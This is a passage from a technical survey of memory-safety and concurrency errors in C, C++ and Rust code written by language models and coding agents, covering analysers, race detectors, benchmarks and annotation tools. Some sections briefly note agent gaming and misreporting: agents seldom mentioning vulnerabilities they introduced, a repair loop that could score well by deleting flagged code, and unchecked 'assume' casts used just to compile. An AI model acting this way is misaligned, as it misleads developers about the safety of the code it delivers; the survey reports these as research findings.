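Chance alone would now put about 130 programs in the first cell, close to the actual 120. ESBMC reported a violation in 55% of the programs that had misbehaved on a test and 60% of those that had not, so with these settings its verdict did not help predict which programs would fail under the sanitizers.

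A second tool adds most when it misses different errors from the first. The near-chance overlap suggests that these two do, and running both flags 1,817 programs, compared with 657 or 1,280 for one alone. But these figures count programs, not errors. The tools may flag one program for two unrelated faults, and many of ESBMC's 1,160 extra programs may fail only on inputs that can never occur. The 99 programs are firmer evidence for using both, because each one has undefined behaviour on a public test and a team that relied on ESBMC alone would have accepted them all.

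The missing verdicts also distort the comparison between people and models. At first ESBMC could not parse 90% of the human programs, mostly because contest programmers often include every standard header with the line `#include <bits/stdc++.h>`, which conflicts with ESBMC's own versions of those headers. None of Gemma's programs contained that line. After the researchers replaced it and made two other small edits, ESBMC reached a verdict on 59% of the human programs and on 33% to 39% of each model's, so the violation rates cover a larger share of the human programs. The verdicts were also not fully repeatable. Timeouts depend on how busy the machine is, and two runs with the same settings disagreed on 537 programs. When ESBMC followed loops for 20 rounds with twice the time limit, more programs timed out and it found fewer violations.

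### What a solver proves about an allocation

Blain and Noiseux (2026) report a far higher rate in *Broken by Default*. They asked each of seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to write code for 500 prompts, and found at least one vulnerability in 55.8% of the 3,500 programs. Blain and Noiseux run a company called Cobalt AI, and their study uses an analyser called COBALT.

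COBALT first searches the code for suspicious patterns. It translates some of the matches into formulas and passes them to Z3, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. The typical pattern is an allocation whose size the code calculates without a check:

```c
int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

An `int` normally takes four bytes, so the code requests 4n bytes. If the machine calculates sizes in 32 bits, they wrap around to zero after 2³² − 1. Z3 finds an n that makes this product wrap around, n = 2³⁰ + 1. Then 4n is 2³² + 4, which wraps to 4. The program receives four bytes, enough for one number, but uses the block as if it had room for about a billion, so its second write is out of bounds.

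Z3 proves that such an n exists, but not that the program can ever receive it, because the formula places no limit on n. The result also depends on the 32-bit assumption. Most current computers calculate sizes in 64 bits, where the same n gives the correct size of 4,294,967,300 bytes. Since the formula describes only the multiplication, Z3 would give the same answer for any program that multiplies an unrestricted 32-bit number by four. Only the pattern search separates a vulnerable program from a safe one, by deciding whether the code contains a check on n.

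Blain and Noiseux chose seven findings, wrote a small test program for each and confirmed six by running the programs. Three of the six were out-of-bounds accesses and one was an oversized request for memory. The other two were a weakly protected password and an injected database query.

Six ordinary tools, including cppcheck, Clang's static analyser and CodeQL, together caught only two of the 90 findings that Z3 had confirmed in an earlier, smaller set of 250 programs. They caught those two only because the same code also called `strcat`, a C function widely considered unsafe. If all 90 findings were real errors, an agent that perfectly repaired everything these tools reported would still leave 88.

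Blain and Noiseux take this as a structural limit of such tools. That seems too strong, since COBALT itself starts from a pattern that any analyser could search for. Deciding which matches matter is harder. An analyser that warned about every unchecked multiplication would raise many false alarms in programs where n is always small.

The 55.8% is not comparable with the 9.3% from the contest programs. Blain and Noiseux wrote their prompts for security-sensitive jobs, and only two of their five categories concern memory errors in C. COBALT flagged 67% of the programs in the memory allocation category and 87% in the integer arithmetic category. The other three cover passwords, cryptography and input such as database queries. The total also combines 1,055 findings that Z3 confirmed with others based only on a pattern match, whereas a contest program counted only if it showed undefined behavior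 when run on a test. Blain and Noiseux did not check any human code, and COBALT would also have flagged `malloc(n * sizeof(int))` if a human had written it.

### Prompts that ask for secure code

Asking older models for secure code made little difference to these errors. Blain and Noiseux repeated 50 of their prompts with a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's request, which told the models to follow good security practice and guard against integer overflow. The share of vulnerable programs fell from 64.8% to 60.8%. The rate for memory allocation hardly changed, although the instruction described the missing check.

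Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan (2025), in *LLM-CSEC*, tested a vaguer request on ten models, mostly small ones such as CodeLlama 7B, along with GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They built 84 prompts from the C and C++ entries in the public catalogue of software weaknesses. Each model answered every prompt twice, once as a "helpful assistant" and once under a system prompt that described it as very good at writing secure code. CodeQL, GitHub's bug-finding analyser, flagged 187 of the 836 files written as the helpful assistant and 181 of the 810 written under the secure-coding system prompt, or 22% in both cases.

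Within the total for all ten models, CodeQL's reports of unchecked return values fell from 241 to 181 under the secure prompt, while its reports of copying into a buffer without checking the size rose from 59 to 68. So the prompt made the models somewhat more likely to include code that checks whether a function succeeded, which is easy to add anywhere, but it did not help with buffer sizes. Some of the improvement came from missing output, since Llama 2 produced code for 62 of the 84 prompts under the secure prompt, down from 83.

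These counts measure what the tools report, which can differ greatly from what is in the code. Shahid and colleagues ran two other analysers on the same files, and no type of weakness appeared in all three tools' reports. CodeQL also needs code that compiles, so files that did not compile count as clean. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* reports that an earlier study of Python code from GitHub Copilot found the weakness it was looking for in 18% of samples with CodeQL and in 74% by reading the code. Analysers also do not take into account what the application is for, which *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) gives as a main reason they so often disagree with experts about generated code.

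Good examples may work better than instructions, but the evidence is weak. For 100 of the contest tasks, Mahmud and colleagues included in the prompt two human-written solutions to other tasks that had no sanitizer or cppcheck findings. The share of programs that the sanitizers flagged fell from 16.8% to 12.9%. With only 20 flagged programs in the group with examples, the test could detect only a drop of about half or more, so the examples may have helped a little or not at all.

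### Agents in existing projects

*SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested coding agents on existing projects, which is closer to how they are normally used. It took 105 memory-safety vulnerabilities from 41 open-source C and C++ projects, which averaged 2,845 files, and traced each vulnerability to the change that introduced it. Chen, Huang and colleagues then restored the project to the version just before that change and asked an agent to add the same feature. A solution counted as correct if it behaved like the original on the project's tests. It counted as secure if an input known to trigger the old vulnerability had no effect and the analyser Semgrep reported nothing new.

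The best combination of agent and model, SWE-agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 46.7% of the tasks correctly and 23.8% both correctly and securely. So about half of its working solutions failed the security check. Some of those failures were false alarms, since Chen and colleagues inspected 120 of the programs that Semgrep had flagged and found no vulnerability in about half. The result also does not show that agents are worse than people, because the researchers chose only tasks in which a human developer had made the mistake.

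Newer agents write working code far more often, but much of it is still insecure. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six frontier agents on 450 tasks based on real vulnerabilities. The agents' code worked in 74% to 91% of tasks. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure in 25.1% of tasks. That figure covers seven languages, including Java and Python, and many kinds of weakness unrelated to memory.

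*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on late-2026 agents and memory errors in C and C++. The researchers chose 20 places in five projects, including the video library FFmpeg and the document software Ghostscript, where a function had once contained a known memory error. They removed the relevant part of each function, described in words what it should do and asked an agent to write it again. The agents could build and run the code.

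Each task came in two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project contained the check needed to prevent the error. In one task, from the smart card library OpenSC, the agent had to add two bytes to the end of a file path and first make sure they would fit. In both versions, GPT-5.6 Sol read another file in the project that did nearly the same thing, but it wrote a bounds check only when that file contained one.

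With five attempts at each of the 20 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the known error in 91% of attempts when the similar code was secure and in 42% when it was not. The other agents, which ran Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GLM 5.3, showed the same pattern. The gap between the two versions ranged from 25 to 49 percentage points and averaged 35.

Sun and colleagues picked places where somebody had already made a mistake and where similar code existed to copy, so these percentages are not general error rates. Their test was also lenient, because an attempt passed if the project compiled and one particular input no longer caused a crash. A passing attempt could still contain other memory errors or do the wrong thing. People copy nearby code too, but no programmers attempted the same tasks, so the study does not show whether they would have done better.

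Simple instructions had more effect on these agents than on the older models. With a one-line reminder to follow good security practice, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the known error in every attempt when the surrounding code was secure and in 68% of attempts when it was insecure. A request to follow the project's existing style widened the gap between secure and insecure surroundings for all five agents, to 55 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers often want new code to match the old, but asking for this in a project that already has memory errors makes new errors more likely.

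The agents usually had the knowledge to avoid these mistakes, so forgetting is not the best explanation for them. When Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents to explain their vulnerable code, the agents cited a similarly vulnerable place elsewhere in the project in about three quarters of cases. A model's account of its own reasons may be wrong, but this one fits the experiment, in which only the nearby code changed. In a separate branch of the same conversation, the researchers asked whether the new code contained any bugs. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the error in 64% of cases, GLM 5.3 in 70% and GPT-6 Astra in 76%. Blain and Noiseux got a similar result with older models, which reviewed 89 of their own flawed programs and recognised 70 as flawed.

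A model can therefore catch many of its own errors on a second look, more than the pessimistic 30% in the previous section's invented example, but someone has to ask it to look again. Before anyone asked, Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the vulnerability in its final message in 12% of the cases where it had introduced one. The figure was 6% for Claude Opus 5 and zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GLM 5.3.

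## Data races and deadlocks in generated concurrent code

A double free like the one in `fill` and `handle` happens every time the program receives the input that triggers it. Data races and deadlocks also depend on timing. The operating system can pause a thread at almost any point and run another, and on a machine with several cores, threads can run at the same time. The same program may therefore work in one run and fail in the next, even with the same input.

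### Two threads and one reference count

Programs often let several threads share an object and keep a count of how many still use it. Each thread calls a function like this one when it has finished, and the last one should free the object:

```c
void release(struct obj *o)
{
    o->refs = o->refs - 1;
    if (o->refs == 0)
        free(o);
}
```

The function is correct in a program with one thread. Suppose threads A and B hold the last two references, so `refs` is 2, and their steps happen in this order:

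| Step | Thread | Action | `refs` afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | reads 2, writes 1 | 1 |
| 2 | B | reads 1, writes 0 | 0 |
| 3 | A | tests `refs` and finds 0 | 0 |
| 4 | B | tests `refs` and finds 0 | 0 |
| 5 | A | frees the object | |
| 6 | B | frees the object again | |

In another order, both threads read 2 before either writes. Both then write 1, so neither finds 0 and the object leaks. If each thread takes three steps (read the count, write it, then test it and free the object if it is zero), there are 20 possible orders. The object is freed correctly in four and leaks in 12. In the other four, one thread uses it after the other has freed it. The symptom can also change between builds, because an optimising compiler may keep the new count in a register instead of reading it again, and then only the leak remains.

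Most orderings of the two threads' steps fail, but a test will nearly always pass because the steps take a few nanoseconds and the threads seldom reach them at the same moment. If one run in ten million fails, a test that runs a million times has a 90% chance of passing every time. The usual fix is a single indivisible operation that subtracts one from the count and returns the previous value. Only one thread can then get 1 back, and that thread frees the object.

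A deadlock occurs when threads wait for each other and none can continue. In *REINS*, Zhang, Pasareanu and Yang (2026) describe one they found in NSPR, a Mozilla system library. Two threads need the same two locks but take them in opposite orders, so if each gets its first lock, neither can get its second. The program makes no invalid memory accesses, so a memory checker won't detect the deadlock.

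### How ThreadSanitizer infers a race

ThreadSanitizer can detect a data race even if the harmful ordering doesn't occur during the run. It reports two accesses to the same memory, at least one of them a write, if nothing in the run forced one to come before the other. Xu, Ze and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *XRust*. Each thread has a clock with one entry per thread, which records how much of every thread's work must already have happened. When a thread releases a lock, the tool copies the thread's clock to the lock. When another thread acquires that lock, the tool raises each entry in the acquiring thread's clock to the lock's value if that is larger.

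Say A writes `refs` when its clock is (1, 0), and B writes it later, when its clock is (0, 1). B's entry for A is 0, which is less than 1, so nothing ordered the two writes and ThreadSanitizer reports a race. It can therefore report the race in `release` even if A finished well before B began, as long as its limited history still contains A's access. If both threads had held the same lock while writing, A would have left (1, 0) on the lock and B's clock would have become (1, 1), which shows that A's write came first.

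An unrelated lock can hide a race from ThreadSanitizer. Suppose A calls `release` and then writes to a log, while B writes to the log and then calls `release`. If a lock protects the log and A happens to write first, that lock orders the two `release` calls and ThreadSanitizer reports nothing. It reports the race only in a run where B writes to the log first.

*Data Race Satisfiability on Array Elements* (2025) found that ThreadSanitizer caught 61% of the racy programs in part of DataRaceBench, a collection of small parallel programs with and without races. Only 73% of ThreadSanitizer's reports were correct. The false reports likely arose because these programs use OpenMP, a system for running loops in parallel, and ThreadSanitizer cannot follow synchronisation inside a library that was not compiled to work with it.

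### Exploring thread orders systematically

Another kind of tool controls the order in which threads run. It replaces the program's threads and locks with versions that pause at each important step so that the tool can choose which thread runs next. Loom, a tool for Rust, tries the permitted orders in turn, skipping some that could not change the result. Shuttle, also for Rust, picks orders at random and can replay any that fail. With only 20 orders to try, such a tool would find the fault in `release` almost at once.

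Loom also covers some of the ways modern hardware can deliver one thread's writes to another late or out of order. Miri imitates these effects only in part, so its documentation recommends loom for complicated code that relies on atomic operations.

The number of orders in which threads can execute their steps grows very quickly. Two threads with ten steps each have 184,756 possible orders, and two with 20 steps each have about 138 billion. Xu and colleagues measured how this affects the search for a race in Binder, the part of Android's kernel that passes messages between programs. In a short test, Shuttle's random search found the race within 27 runs on each of 20 attempts. When they added other driver operations around the same two operations, the search failed on all five attempts of 300 runs each. Their own tool, XRust, concentrates thread switches around accesses to shared data and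 needed 71 runs on average.

An agent can also suggest which orders of events to try. In REINS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the code, guesses at a bug and lists the few events that must happen in a certain order to trigger it. A scheduler then forces that order. Zhang and colleagues tested REINS on 1,500 bugs that others had inserted into C and C++ programs. It triggered 769, compared with 731 for the best existing tool and 439 for a purely random scheduler. Each tool ran only once, so the lead of 38 may be partly luck. Running the program was essential for testing the agent's guesses, because most did not lead to a bug. In one program studied more closely, 17.6% of the guesses it pursued did.

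REINS also found six unknown bugs in Mozilla's code, three of which the developers have fixed. One was in SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine, which keeps a flag for whether any WebAssembly code is loaded and uses it when handling out-of-bounds accesses. The main thread removes the last piece of code and finds that none is left. Before it clears the flag, a second thread loads new code and sets the flag, which the main thread then clears. The second thread's next out-of-bounds access skips the check that should have turned it into an ordinary JavaScript error, and the process crashes. A lock protected the list of code and the flag was atomic, so this was not a data race, which is what ThreadSanitizer detects.

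### Static race detectors

To find a race without running the program, an analyser has to determine which pointers may refer to the same memory, which locks a thread holds at each access, and whether two pieces of code can run at once. When it cannot determine one of these, it risks a false alarm or a missed race.

*RacerF* (2025) compares several such tools on 794 race-free and 235 racy C programs from a yearly competition for verification tools. RacerF raised only four false alarms, each on a program where an intricate condition rules out the race. Another tool, Goblint, never reports a race. It either proves that a program has none or gives no answer. A team that accepted only programs with such a proof would be using Goblint as an enforcing analysis for C, and would have to rewrite correct code that Goblint could not prove race-free, possibly a lot of it. *Beyond Locks and Thread IDs*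 (2026) extends this kind of analysis to several ways of coordinating threads that earlier tools of the same kind largely did not cover.

Whether a reported data race needs repair depends partly on the language. *An End-to-End Approach for Fixing Concurrency Bugs via SHB-Based Context Extractor* (2026) cites studies that found most data races harmless. It studies Java, where a race can produce a wrong value but cannot corrupt memory. In C and C++, a race that looks harmless in the source may become harmful once the compiler optimises the code.

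### What Rust excludes and what it allows

Safe Rust rejects the faulty reference count. Its simplest shared pointer, `Rc`, keeps a plain count like `refs`, but the compiler does not let an `Rc` pass to another thread. `Arc`, the version for threads, uses the indivisible subtraction. The compiler tracks this with two markers on types. `Send` means a value may move to another thread, and `Sync` means several threads may refer to it at once. Rust's `Mutex` also holds the data it protects, so safe code cannot reach the data without taking the lock.

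A mutex has to let threads change data that other threads also refer to. Safe code normally forbids this, so the mutex uses unsafe code behind a safe interface. Tiffany and colleagues consider this sound because the mutex uses atomic operations internally.

The compiler still accepts a program in which two threads take two locks in opposite orders. It also accepts code that locks correctly at every access and relies on information that is out of date. Xu and colleagues call this a logical race, and found one in rnull, a Linux disk driver written in Rust. Simplified, the function that changes the disk's block size looked like this:

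```rust
fn set_block_size(&self, size: u32) -> Result<(), Busy> {
    if self.config.lock().powered {
        return Err(Busy);
    }
    self.config.lock().block_size = size;
    Ok(())
}
```

The function should refuse to change the block size while the disk is on. It takes the lock to check whether the disk is on, releases it, and takes it again to store the new size. If another thread switches the disk on between the check and the update, the disk starts with blocks of 512 bytes and the stored setting then changes to 4,096. Holding the lock from the check to the update fixes this.

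To find such errors without a written specification, XRust runs two operations in each order, one after the other, then runs them at the same time. It reports any result that matches neither order. For the block size, one order gives 512 for both the disk and the setting, and the other gives 4,096 for both. In 1,654 tests on Linux's Rust drivers, XRust found the rnull error and another in Binder, where a cancelled transaction could keep memory it should have released.

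A logical race can corrupt memory when unsafe code relies on an assumption that the race breaks. In CVE-2025-68260, a Binder vulnerability from 2025, one thread moved notifications to a temporary list and then released the lock. Another thread could remove a notification from that list while the first was still using it, which corrupted the list's pointers. The removal was in an unsafe block that relied on a notification always being in its owner's list or in no list.

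### Concurrent programs written by models

The largest test of generated concurrent code uses Java. Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, gave 23 models 115 tasks based on a textbook and checked each program with Java Pathfinder, which runs a program through its possible thread orders up to a limit on depth and time. The models could not compile or run anything first. These are the results for the four best:

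| Model | Correct (of 115) | With a data race | With a deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89 | 6 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 78 | 7 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 69 | 7 | 1 |

About 7% to 10% of each model's programs had a race or a deadlock. The real rates may be higher, because the published categories don't account for every failure. GPT-5 solved 20 more tasks than GPT-4o, but its programs had almost as many races, and much of its lead came from more of its code compiling. Some programs by other models avoided races only because they never started a second thread, and Huang and colleagues counted those as failures.

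Java Pathfinder is thorough only within its limits, and it does not check whether a program does what it is supposed to do. When the researchers read 115 of the programs it had passed, they found 106 correct. The other nine had faults such as threads that did not end properly or never interacted. No people attempted the tasks under the same conditions, so the study does not show whether models write more races than programmers do.

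In *Can Agentic LLMs Write Task-Based Parallel Code?*, Bantel, Roth and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models write 175 numerical programs in C++, 140 of them parallel. The agents could compile and test their code, and a standing instruction told them to avoid data races and to test with several thread counts. Of the 108 programs that an agent compiled at least once, 90 gave the right answer, compared with five of the 67 that it never compiled.

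Few of the failures came from concurrency. Bantel and colleagues traced two to missing or incorrect dependencies between tasks and one to a program that waited for a task it never created. In one of the dependency failures, Qwen3.8-27B wrote a program that should have listed the matrix blocks each task used, but listed the local variables that pointed to those blocks. OpenMP then tracked the addresses of the variables, and the tasks ran in no reliable order.

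These counts include only errors that changed the output. The researchers ran each program twice at each of seven thread counts and compared the results with a reference. They did not use ThreadSanitizer, so a program with a race counts as a success if it gave the right answer in those runs. The model Qwen3.6-35B also passed seven of its parallel tasks with serial code, which cannot have data races.

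Deadlocks can take much longer than a benchmark run to appear. The team behind FuzzingBrain, a system for finding and patching vulnerabilities, wrote more than 90% of its code with help from models. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025) describes how one of the system's services froze after a few hours because of a deadlock between locks in Go. The team found debugging harder because they did not know the generated code well, though a person may have written the faulty lines.

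The best agents of late 2026 may do better than any of the models in these studies. None of the studies ran a race detector on concurrent C, C++ or Rust written by these agents, so the agents' error rate on such code is unknown.

### Models that look for races and repair them

There is more evidence on how well newer models recognise races. Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, asked 14 models to judge 500 short C programs, 100 of them for data races. Half of those 100 contained a race. The models had no tools and could not reason at length before answering. They caught between 37% and 97% of the races.

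Errors were harder to detect in longer programs. Claude Opus 4.7, the best model overall, caught 92% of errors across all five kinds in the study, but only 78% in programs of 101 to 200 lines. In about a quarter of missed cases, the models had identified the error but then concluded that it was harmless.

*Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) reports that Jain and Purandare (2026) also found frontier models reliable at detecting races and deadlocks in small programs. That finding assumed that all threads see memory operations in one common order, which real hardware does not guarantee. The later paper studied a database of about 406,000 lines, so the agent had to choose which parts to read. It also could not determine from the source code the order in which the threads had actually run.

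When code is too incomplete to run, a model's prediction can be used instead of a tool, but it is a weak substitute. In *Learning Reasoning World Models for Parallel Code*, Singh, Guha and colleagues (2026) trained small models to predict from the source whether a program contains a race. Their 7-billion-parameter model improved from 64% to 73% on DataRaceBench.

False alarms matter less if the agent has to prove that a race is real. *Mizzle* (2026) provides a logic for such proofs, which the proof assistant Rocq checks. In one small OCaml program, parallel iterations of a loop write to positions looked up in a table. The agent worked out that iterations 0 and 5 both write to position 533. Each run took under two minutes and cost less than $0.56. Such a proof establishes that one race exists but doesn't rule out others.

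The best evidence on repair comes from Uber, which has about 100 million lines of Go. Its tests, run with Go's version of ThreadSanitizer, find 5 to 15 new races a day, and developers took 11 days on average to fix one. *DR.FIX* (Behrang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gives models the race report, the relevant code and examples of similar past repairs. Over 18 months the system produced patches for 224 of 404 races, and developers accepted 193 of the patches. It used GPT-4o and other models that are now old, so current agents can probably fix more.

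Many of these races have small causes. In one common pattern, a function starts a second thread, and both threads store their errors in the same variable, `err`. In Go, `=` assigns to an existing variable and `:=` declares a new one. Changing `=` to `:=` in the second thread gives it its own `err`, which removes the race without a lock.

Behrang and colleagues warn that simply adding locks can produce wrong fixes that are harder to detect. For example, an agent could try to repair `release` by taking a global lock for the subtraction, releasing it, and taking it again for the test. ThreadSanitizer reported the original function in almost any run. With the lock in place, the accesses no longer race, so it would report nothing unless the threads happened to run in an order that triggered the bug. The agent would see a clean report and stop, although the object could still be freed twice. A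 tool that explores thread orders would catch the mistake, since only six orders remain and four of them fail.

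## Agents that repair analyser findings and add safety annotations

An agent can apply static analysis to C code by running a bug-finding analyser and repairing what it reports, or by adding annotations that let a compiler enforce a memory rule across the code. Mistakes are less dangerous with annotations, because a wrong annotation usually stops the program instead of leaving it open to attack.

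### Repairing what CodeQL reports

Sriram, Pradhan and Saha (2026), in *Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code*, tried the first approach on 5,000 small programming tasks, such as sorting and string processing. Their system has four stages:

1. A model receives the task in words, with a short security checklist, and writes a C program.
2. GCC compiles the program. If that succeeds, CodeQL searches it for problems such as out-of-bounds accesses, unlimited copying into a buffer and unchecked return values.
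3. If either tool reports a problem, the model receives the report and revises the program, up to three times. The prompt also contains advice from earlier tasks, with up to seven good practices from clean programs and up to three warnings from flawed ones.
4. KLEE examines the best version once. KLEE is a symbolic executor, which runs a program on symbols instead of actual inputs, follows the branches they could take, and uses a solver to find inputs that cause an error.

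The system stores KLEE's results but never has the model repair what KLEE finds. When it chooses advice for later tasks, it favours programs that passed. It gives that advice as short instructions because small models may copy example code without adapting it.

Sriram and colleagues tested the full system with two small, old models. The first three rows show percentages of the 5,000 tasks.

| | DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, without repair | With repair | CodeLlama 7B, without repair | With repair |
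|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not compile | 42.4 | 21.8 | 45.6 | 27.5 |
| Compiled, with CodeQL findings | 34.6 | 15.2 | 48.5 | 19.3 |
| Compiled, no CodeQL findings | 22.9 | 63.1 | 5.9 | 53.2 |
| Total CodeQL findings | 3,292 | 1,870 | 15,088 | 2,463 |

The number of findings fell by 43% for DeepSeek and 84% for CodeLlama, even though more programs compiled and CodeQL therefore had more to check. Among programs that compiled, the share with no findings rose from 11% to 73% for CodeLlama and from about 40% to 81% for DeepSeek. (Sriram and colleagues give DeepSeek's starting figure as 65%, apparently because they counted programs that did not compile as clean.)

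The most common problem left after repair was a missing check on an input function such as `scanf`. If the input is not a number, `scanf` leaves the variable unset, and a program that ignores the return value may use whatever was in memory as a size or an index. CodeQL had reported these cases and the fix takes one line, so the models' weakness is a better explanation for the missing checks than any limit of the analyser.

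KLEE could analyse nearly every program that compiled. But Sriram and colleagues do not report how often it found a violation, so the study does not show how many errors remained in programs that CodeQL had passed. That figure would have been the most useful for judging whether a report with no findings can be trusted.

The researchers also did not test whether the programs did what the task required. A program that does nothing would compile, pass both tools and get the maximum score, so the model could improve its results by deleting any code that CodeQL flagged. The system had up to four attempts per task, while the comparison had one. The researchers have not yet measured how much the stored advice contributed.

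### CodeMender

CodeMender, an agent from Google DeepMind, uses much stronger models and checks its repairs in more ways. According to *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025), it uses a debugger, static analysis, fuzzing and solvers. A second model compares the old and new code for unintended changes in behaviour, and the agent revises its patch if that model finds any. People review every patch before it goes to a project.

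In one case the crash report showed a heap buffer overflow, but the cause was in how the program tracked nested XML elements. An agent that only added a bounds check at the point of the crash would have left that cause in place. Mierczuk and colleagues often saw incomplete repairs of this kind.

Popa and Flynn report that CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in its first six months, some to projects as large as 4.5 million lines. They don't say how many patches the agent proposed or reviewers rejected, so its success rate can't be calculated from this figure. Google made CodeMender available to customers as a preview in July 2026. Tarre (2026) reports in *Google launches CodeMender to scan & fix vulnerabilities* that the agent still drafts fixes for developers to review.

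### Enforcing a rule instead of searching for errors

Apple has millions of lines of C and C++ that it does not expect to rewrite soon. *Eliminating Entire Classes of Memory Safety Vulnerabilities in C and C++* (Coughlin, 2025), a talk to compiler developers, calls bug-finding tools "useful but not comprehensive" and describes a different approach, in which the compiler accepts only a restricted form of the language. Each restriction combines a rule that the compiler can check one function at a time, annotations in which the programmer states what a function may assume, and run-time checks for anything the compiler cannot verify at compile time.

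For array bounds in C, Apple developed an extension to the Clang compiler called `-fbounds-safety`. This function, adapted from Coughlin's talk, numbers the elements of an array and contains a mistake:

```c
void number_all(int *__counted_by(count) buf, size_t count)
{
    for (size_t i = 0; i <= count; ++i)   /* should be i < count */
        buf[i] = i;
}
```

The annotation `__counted_by(count)` means that `buf` points to `count` integers. If `count` is 10, the valid positions are 0 to 9, but the loop also writes to position 10. An ordinary C compiler allows that write. With `-fbounds-safety`, the compiler inserts a check before each access, and the program stops when `i` reaches 10. An attacker who can trigger the bug can still crash the program, but cannot use it to overwrite other data.

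Pointers inside a function need no annotation, because the compiler stores each one with the upper and lower limits of its memory block. It uses those limits to check that a caller passes a buffer of at least `count` elements. If it cannot determine a pointer's limits, it rejects the code.

These checks should also stop the buffer overflow that can follow `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`, which Blain and Noiseux studied, even if the agent doesn't notice that the multiplication can overflow. If the multiplication wraps around and the program receives only four bytes, the pointer's limit is also four bytes, and the check stops the program when it tries to write a second integer.

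Coughlin estimates that adding the annotations takes about one hour per 2,000 lines. At that rate, one person would need 90 hours to annotate curl's roughly 180,000 lines. The compiler can check an annotation by analysing one function, but whoever writes it often has to read the callers too, since the size of a buffer may depend on code in another file. For this reason, Coughlin wants tools to infer annotations automatically. The work seems well suited to an agent because it is tedious and the compiler can check the result.

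### Microsoft's MSA

Checked C, a dialect of C, works in a similar way. It replaces ordinary pointers with three types, which point to a single object, an array with stated bounds, or an array that ends in a zero, such as a string. A tool called 3C can infer some of the annotations by following each array from where the program allocates it. But 3C handles only bounds that are a single variable or a constant.

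Mohammed, Lal and colleagues (2024) built MSA to fill in the annotations that 3C leaves out, as described in *Enabling Memory Safety of C Programs using LLMs*. One function in the file server vsftpd copies text and inserts an extra character before some line breaks. In the worst case every character is a line break, so the output buffer must hold twice as many characters as the input. GPT-4 can infer the bound `count(in_len * 2)` from the loop, but 3C cannot express it.

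MSA runs 3C first and then gives GPT-4 one function at a time. It starts with functions that call no others, so that when GPT-4 gets to a caller, it already has the annotations for the functions that caller uses. MSA asks for ten answers to each question and takes the most common one. If a function receives an array without its length, GPT-4 can add a parameter for the length, and later steps change the callers to pass it.

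The researchers tested MSA on five programs, including the Lua interpreter and the compression library libarchive. These needed 1,167 bounds annotations, counting only a sample from libarchive. 3C supplied 245 of them, or 21%. Of the remaining 922, MSA got 797 right, got 80 wrong and left 45 blank. Together, the two tools supplied 89% of the annotations correctly, based on the researchers' own inspection of MSA's answers.

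That gain over 3C would probably be smaller on typical code, because Mohammed and colleagues chose programs on which 3C had done poorly. Many of the annotations were also easy. Of MSA's 797 correct answers, 532 were `count(0)`, which means only that a string ends with a zero. For pointers to ordinary arrays, which usually require working out a length, MSA got 212 of 272 right, or 78%.

The researchers also gave GPT-4 a whole program at once. On four small programs, it got 19 of 53 annotations right, compared with 46 when MSA split up the work. Unlike the AI that Keller imagines, GPT-4 did much better with only a few pointers to consider, though newer models would presumably manage more.

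The researchers completed the conversion of vsftpd by hand, correcting or adding 11 annotations and changing another 148 lines to satisfy the Checked C compiler. They estimate that MSA did 58% of the work. The converted server then ran without any of the new checks stopping it.

### What a wrong annotation can do

One of MSA's 80 mistakes was in Lua, where a function receives a pointer to the top of a stack and reads the `n` items below it. MSA declared that the pointer had `n` items above it instead. With that annotation, the program would stop on its first valid read. A bound that is too small can therefore break a working program, but the failure is visible.

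A bound that is too large requires callers to supply more elements than the function needs. If a function declares that it needs 20 elements and a caller has only 10, either the compiler rejects the call or a check stops the program there. This is why Mohammed, Lal and colleagues (2025) say in *LLM Assistance for Memory Safety* that a model's wrong annotations "cannot compromise memory safety".

Their statement assumes that the compiler checks the code on both sides of the call. But Checked C lets programmers convert a program gradually, with checked and unchecked code side by side. According to *AEGIS* (2025), the dialect then guarantees that code in a checked region can't be the cause of an out-of-bounds access. The program can still have one, because unchecked code may pass a bad pointer into the checked region.

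Programmers can also use an "assume" cast, which makes the Checked C compiler accept a bound without checking it. Mohammed and colleagues used one in vsftpd, where a function tests whether the first character of a string is a hyphen and, in one branch, reads the second. That read is safe because the first character was not the terminating zero, but the compiler could not prove this. Such a cast has the same weakness as an unsafe block in Rust, and an agent trying only to get its code to compile could use one anywhere.

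### Bounds annotations in libwebp

CodeMender has added `-fbounds-safety` annotations to parts of libwebp, Google's library for WebP images. The library's public history contains a series of such changes by Arman Hasanzadeh, who is credited on the CodeMender project. Each comes with a paragraph of reasoning, which the agent probably wrote.

The simplest annotations require reading only a line or two of code. The function `GetLE32` builds a number from four bytes, so Hasanzadeh gives its input a count of 4 in *Add fbounds-safety annotations for data*. The pointer `bit_depths`, which Popa and Flynn use as an example, took more work. In *Add fbounds-safety annotations for bit_depths*, Hasanzadeh traces it back through two callers to the structure that holds the array and its length.

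Some annotations are correct only because of how other code behaves. In a second change, titled "Add fbounds-safety annotations for data", Hasanzadeh declares that an image has height × width bytes. The function also takes a row length, which would be larger than the width if the rows had padding, but its only caller passes the width for both. If someone later adds a caller with padded rows, the program could stop on a valid image, but it could not read past the end of the buffer.

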